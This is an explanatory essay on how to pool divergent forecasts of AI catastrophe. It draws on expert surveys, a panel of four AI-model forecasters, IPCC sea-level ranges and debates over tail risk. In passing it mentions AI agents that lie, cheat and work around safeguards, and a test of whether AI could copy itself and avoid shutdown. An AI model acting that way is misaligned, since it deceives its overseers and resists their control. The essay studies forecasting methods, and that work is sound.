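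Other results from the tournament are weak and conflicting evidence about which participants to believe. According to the institute's announcement, participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Their AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, as well as whatever they know about AI.

But the experts did not exaggerate every risk. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, the risk with the best historical data. He warns that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities, so all the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

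AI experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-range questions, so that accuracy doesn't show which group's long-range forecasts to trust. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' forecasts, would favour the low estimates. Counting only the top fifth of scorers lowers the median probability of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.24% among AI experts and from 0.38% to 0.088% among superforecasters.

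However, that top fifth of AI experts is only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they belong to a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted experts about equally well.

### Who is on the panel

The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule. About 42% of the XPT's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on existential risk. Recruiting the experts differently could have produced a very different median.

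Losing a few participants can also move a median when forecasts cover such a wide range. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered a further survey. The median of their original forecasts of extinction from AI was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group.

The median is least stable when a panel splits into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the camps were equal in size and every member gave their camp's figure, the mean would be 10% and the log-odds pool 1.7%. Adding one sceptic would make the median 0.12%, while adding one worried participant instead would make it 20%. Either addition would hardly change the mean or the log-odds pool.

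### Surveys that give both a mean and a median

In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, two questions covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One was about future AI advances as the cause, and the other was specifically about human inability to control advanced AI. Neither set a deadline. A smaller survey in February 2026, of leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk, covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public.

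| Survey and cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Summit attendees, any cause | 25% | 34% |

For the first question, the mean is more than three times the median. Someone with a 10% threshold for action would act on the mean but not on the median.

AI researchers' answers to the two questions are also inconsistent in a way that no pooling rule can fix. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the narrower question produced a higher mean and twice the median, which suggests that many answers were rough impressions.

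Among the summit attendees, the mean is only about a third higher than the median because most of them considered the risk substantial. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. However, the attendees had chosen to work on existential risk, so their broad agreement that the risk is high is partly a result of who was invited.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Some low forecasts may therefore come from experts who have never considered the arguments for worry. That would weaken the case for the log-odds pool, which suits considered opinions. But the finding could also arise because people who are already worried choose to learn more about safety.

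### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Headlines about catastrophic AI risk often describe very different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

Most of this difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined. The 272 experts counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Under the XPT's definition, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

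The pooling rules also differed. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published figures are means. Means are practical here because they still add up to 100 across the five levels, whereas medians might not. But they also give more influence than medians do to experts who put many points on the worst level, so readers can't directly compare these results with the XPT's medians.

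### Slow and rapid AI progress

LEAP uses the same 10% definition of catastrophe as the XPT, but its forecasts are more recent. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

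| Median expert forecast of AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress makes the later forecasts five times as high and the 2030 forecast more than 12 times as high. The XPT's follow-up survey found a similar pattern. When respondents assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

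A weighted mean is the correct rule for combining one person's forecasts for different futures, as it was with the two theories about a dam. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and considers no other possibility. If they give rapid progress a 25% chance, their overall forecast must be 2%. If they later raise that chance to 75%, their forecast must rise to 4%. Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress in recent years may therefore need to raise their estimates of the risk, even if they have heard no new argument that AI is dangerous.

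This reasoning doesn't determine how to combine different people's forecasts, and LEAP's medians could hide a worried minority just as the XPT's do.

The definition of harm also makes a large difference. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a higher chance on this question, 70%.

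### A panel of four AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

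The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. Its definition of an AI-caused catastrophe is similar to LEAP's.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Median of four AI models | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The lowest forecast for 2050 was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts is 6%, so the middle two add up to 12%. The mean is therefore 5.25%, and the log-odds pool is about 4.5%.

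Here the median is higher than the mean because the outlier is the lowest forecast. The three results are close together because none of the forecasts is near zero. But if GPT-6 Astra's forecast had been 50%, the median would still be 6%, while the mean would be about 16%. A warning from one of only four models could therefore have no effect on a published median.

### Whether four models are four opinions

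Agreement among the models is informative only if they reach their answers somewhat independently. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) notes that ten cloned advisers with the same information are worth no more than one.

A simple formula covers the cases between clones and fully independent forecasters. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts then reduces error as much as averaging this number of independent forecasts:

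n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and at 0.8 they are worth about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind helps little, since even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth only two independent forecasters.

The four models' forecasts are likely to be somewhat correlated, because two companies made all four and models from the same company may share much of their training. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. Separate searches could make their evidence more varied, but they may lead all four models to the same well-known surveys. The dashboard updates weekly, but repeated forecasts of 6% would not be independent confirmation if the evidence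 stayed the same.

The forecasts for 2050 show that the models are not identical. The middle two forecasts add up to 12% and neither is above 7.5%, so Fable 5.1's must be at least 4.5%, which is three times the forecast from Opus 5, a model from the same company. All four forecasts were close to or above the 2% median of LEAP's experts, so they are not simply copies of that figure.

But models can give different answers and still share an error. If the true risk is 20%, all four forecasts are too low, and if it is 0.1%, all four are too high. To measure how correlated the models' errors are, researchers would need to test them on many questions with known outcomes and see whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. A model's average accuracy doesn't measure this correlation. The institute reports that one AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting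 benchmark in July 2026, but four equally accurate models could still make the same mistakes. Errors might also be more or less correlated on questions about catastrophes than on ordinary questions.

Human forecasters share sources too. The XPT gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% estimate on the list as the most extreme respectable view and avoided going above it. If so, the list lowered some of the highest forecasts before any pooling rule was applied.

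## How AI risk forecasting can use outlier forecasts

When forecasters are as divided as they are on AI catastrophe, an organiser can publish both the median and the mean with almost no extra work. The disagreement can also guide research and spending.

### Publishing the spread

Along with the pooled forecast, an organiser can publish every individual forecast, the share of forecasters above the action threshold, and the outliers' reasons. For the panel of ten, readers would learn that one member's forecast is above the 1% threshold, and what that member has seen or assumed. The same details from the XPT would have shown how worried the top 5% of its forecasters were.

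Readers have different probability thresholds, so they need to know what share of forecasters is above each of several thresholds. On the panel, one forecaster in ten gives a probability above 1%, the same forecaster is above 5%, and nobody is above 25%. Forecasters' reasons are harder to collect, but without them a reader can't tell whether an outlier forecast reflects a real finding or a mistake. In a small panel, publishing the reasons may also reveal who the dissenter is, which brings back the career pressures that anonymity removes.

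Readers can also mistake a share of forecasters for a probability, reading "10% of forecasters are above the threshold" as "a 10% chance of disaster". LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

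### The IPCC's 2021 sea-level ranges

In 2007 the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its main sea-level range because it had no method it trusted. By 2021 it had several methods that disagreed, and Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* how it published the disagreement. The IPCC started with four probability distributions for sea level in 2100, each based on a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two came from sets of ice-sheet models, one from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and one from a formal survey of experts.

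The IPCC drew a probability box, or p-box, around the distributions instead of averaging them. Suppose one method puts the middle two-thirds of its probability on a rise between 0.6 and 1.0 metres, and another puts it between 0.8 and 1.6 metres. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.6 metres, and both methods give at least a two-thirds chance of a rise within it. A wide box shows that the methods disagree. The IPCC published a narrower box with medium confidence and a wider one, covering all four methods, with low confidence.

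Under very high emissions, the IPCC's main range for sea level rise by 2100 was 0.63 to 1.01 metres, according to *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a briefing from ICCI, a group that works on ice and climate. The IPCC added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out", as quoted on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. Unlike the 2007 warning, this one included a height that an engineer could design for. But the IPCC gave no probability for it, so a planner still can't compare it with an action threshold.

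There is less evidence on whether planners use such warnings. *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections* covers 253 coastal practitioners in 49 countries. Only 72% used sea-level projections. Among locations with comparable data, 53% planned for a single projection and 13% considered an unlikely high-end case. The survey ran from November 2020 to August 2021, and the IPCC published its report in that final month, so the new format could not have had much effect on the results. The results suggest that many readers will reduce any set of forecasts to one number if they can.

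### Dissents in intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies have long let an agency that disagrees add its own view to a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives their joint view. In October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case, and the bureau proved to be right.

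The recorded dissent had little effect. Few members of Congress read the full classified estimate before they voted to authorise war, and the public version left out the bureau's broader objection. This is one notorious case, so it can't show how often officials use recorded dissents. The dissenter was also less worried than the majority, which is a reason to publish low outliers as well as high ones.

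Readers also can't tell from a dissent in words alone how far apart the two sides are. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out that analysts always have a coherent basis for stating a probability as a number, however subjective it is. The bureau could have stated its own probability that Iraq had restarted the programme and asked the other agencies for theirs.

### Looking for what divides the camps

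Once the dissenters' reasons are public, researchers can look for evidence that would change either side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", whose main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

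The organisers chose people who disagreed. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, while the organisers expected the worried participants to say more than 10%. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk.

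| Median answer, except for the range | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
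| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The discussions caused little of the small movement in the medians. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

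Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and might change people's forecasts for 2100. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

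A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is, which limits how far they can expect any question to move them. A sceptic at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, assign more than a 10% chance to ever moving to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux, in which a worried participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of a result that would lower their forecast to 6.2%. Without that result, the forecast would have to rise to 29.7%. Small expected movements therefore don't show that people are stubborn, and a surprising result could still move them a long way.

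The two camps also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about research into keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A research programme that addressed only one camp's questions might not change the other camp's views.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably weak. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. The XPT gave no sign that good short-range forecasters judge long-term risks better, which weakens the first reader's argument.

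AI could make cruxes easier to find, since a model can answer thousands of conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, and compare what happens with what the AI predicted.

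### Three decisions for the panel of ten

Decision-makers can't always wait for the two camps to agree. Suppose the panel's disaster would still cause a loss of 100, but no single measure would prevent all of it. An emergency plan costs 0.01 and would prevent 10 of that loss, so its threshold is a 0.1% chance of disaster. Rebuilding costs 4.5 and would prevent the other 90, so its threshold is 5%.

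| Forecast used | Expected saving from the plan (cost 0.01) | Expected saving from rebuilding (cost 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The nine, and the median: 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Log-odds pool: 0.17% | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| Mean: 2.09% | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| The dissenter: 20% | 2 | 18 |

The emergency plan is an easy choice, and the panel can make it without settling who is right. The nine expect the plan to break even, and the dissenter expects it to save 200 times its cost.

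Only the dissenter's forecast would justify rebuilding. If the forecasts come from two rival theories, as in the earlier dam example, rebuilding is justified once the dissenter's theory has about a one in four chance of being right. A single forecast given without an explanation rarely deserves that much confidence.

The third option is a study to test the dissenter's theory. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being right and the study would settle the question. If the study confirms the theory, rebuilding saves an expected 18 at a cost of 4.5, a net gain of 13.5. That result has a 10% chance, so the study is worth up to 1.35, or 30% of the cost of rebuilding. If the study would instead support a correct theory 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a positive result raises the estimated risk to 9.5%. That still justifies rebuilding, but the study is worth only 0.68.

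A reader who saw only the mean would not know that there was a rival theory to test.

A study is also worth less the longer it takes. If half the risk falls before a perfect study ends, the study's value drops from 1.35 to about 0.5. TEPCO's managers could have combined their study of the Japan Trench with cheap protection and set a date for deciding on further protection. Kopp and colleagues describe coastal plans that similarly start with steps planners are unlikely to regret and specify what planners will do if the sea reaches certain levels.

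For some decisions about AI, the two camps may not need to agree either. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Those figures are close to the camps' medians of 1% and 32%, so any measure warranted at a risk below 1% would be warranted under either median.

### The size of the loss

These calculations treat the size of the loss as known. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that it can't be known for some disasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) discuss pandemics, one of which can kill thousands of times as many people as another. They consider yes-or-no forecasts useless for managing such risks, because the chance that losses will cross a threshold doesn't indicate how far beyond it they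 may go.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They see better probabilities and protection against extreme losses as complementary. In their illustration, officials who want to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases if they rely on ordinary forecasters, but only 16% if they rely on superforecasters. Policymakers then decide separately how many false alarms to tolerate. But the illustration is based on events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasting methods work on tail risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fade as events become rarer.

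Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the idea that the two approaches complement each other. If P(x) is the probability that a loss exceeds x, the part of the expected loss that comes from events above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity.

A yes-or-no forecast supplies only the first term. If there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, that term is 10,000 expected deaths. Suppose P(x) follows a power law above the threshold, shrinking in proportion to x^(−α). The full answer is then α/(α − 1) times the first term, which is 20,000 deaths if α is 2 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, although in reality the world's population limits it. Taleb and colleagues put α below 1 for both pandemics and wars.

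This is a strong objection to using a single forecast, such as one of "more than 1,000 deaths", to decide how much to spend. It is weaker for extinction, because an extinction forecast already specifies how many living people would die. Forecasting losses of several sizes also helps. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the AI forecasting dashboard AIRO does this, with questions that range from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Smaller losses happen often enough for forecasts of them to be checked, and they may provide clues about larger ones. Tetlock and colleagues also accept that assessing extreme risks requires forecasting the whole range of outcomes. The forecasts for the largest losses would still be the least reliable.

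### Extreme claims and strategic warnings

If a lone forecast can justify action, people may exploit that. Tetlock and colleagues warn that strict precaution gives anyone with a frightening enough story "de facto veto power" over a technology. They cite genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and limit their strictest precautions to dangers that multiply and can spread through a whole system, as infections do. Tetlock and colleagues answer that somebody must still decide which stories are too implausible to act on, and that this means judging probability even if nobody states a number.

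The action threshold doesn't guard against exaggerated warnings if the person giving the warning can also choose the size of the loss. At a one-in-a-million probability, claiming a loss of 10 billion justifies spending 10,000, and claiming a larger loss justifies spending more. An organiser can limit this by fixing the loss and the available measures before collecting forecasts, and by capping any one person's weight. Decision-makers also need to count the harm a precaution might cause, which can include other catastrophes. Many cheap precautions may still be unaffordable in total, so decision-makers have to rank warnings by the expected savings per unit of spending.

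Some warnings may not be sincere. Harford observes that people make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation, and that the early economic forecaster Roger Babson succeeded by advertising the forecasts he got right. A high estimate of AI risk can also show loyalty to a group that takes the danger seriously. Low estimates can be strategic too, since a company that would have to pay for a precaution has a reason to call it unnecessary.

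Asking dissenters for near-term predictions makes bluffing riskier. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because they show who is consistently accurate about AI progress. If someone claims a 20% risk but can't name any observation that would raise or lower it, decision-makers can do little with the claim. But a bluffer can also make good near-term forecasts, so this check works better against careless warnings than calculated ones.

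### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the more basic objection that these probabilities should not inform policy, whether pooled or not. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or to a trusted theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with counts of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither basis. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than experts' guesses.

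They also don't think a forecaster's track record can fill the gap. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster will have the better log score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

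Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. If all the questions were about rare events, the difference would show much sooner. By the formula used earlier to compare track records, about 200 independent questions, each with a true chance of 0.1%, would be enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1%. The lack of comparable cases remains a serious problem, though, because nobody can find 200 independent events that resemble human extinction from AI.

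Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to think the estimates are too high, including the kinds of people who choose to work on AI or forecasting. They acknowledge reasons for underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Even the panel's emergency plan fails that test unless it has other uses, because it only breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. One reader replied that policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger if the forecasts are so unreliable.

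Ajeya Cotra, who is far more worried about AI, partly agrees with them. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because people are biased. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. Yet Cotra thinks that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

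Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Cotra fears that these cautious standards could be fatal with AI because it changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When its researchers tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked because participants avoided working without AI by dropping out or changing which tasks they submitted.

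Cotra proposes speeding up the science rather than lowering its standards. Researchers can already study public examples of AI agents that lie, cheat and work around safeguards, and Cotra sees a real chance of enough agreement to support serious technical standards in time. This approach would suit the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who wanted demonstrations more than theory. The hardest decisions are about costly measures that would have to start before such evidence exists, because a government must then either act on disputed probabilities or accept the risk of waiting.
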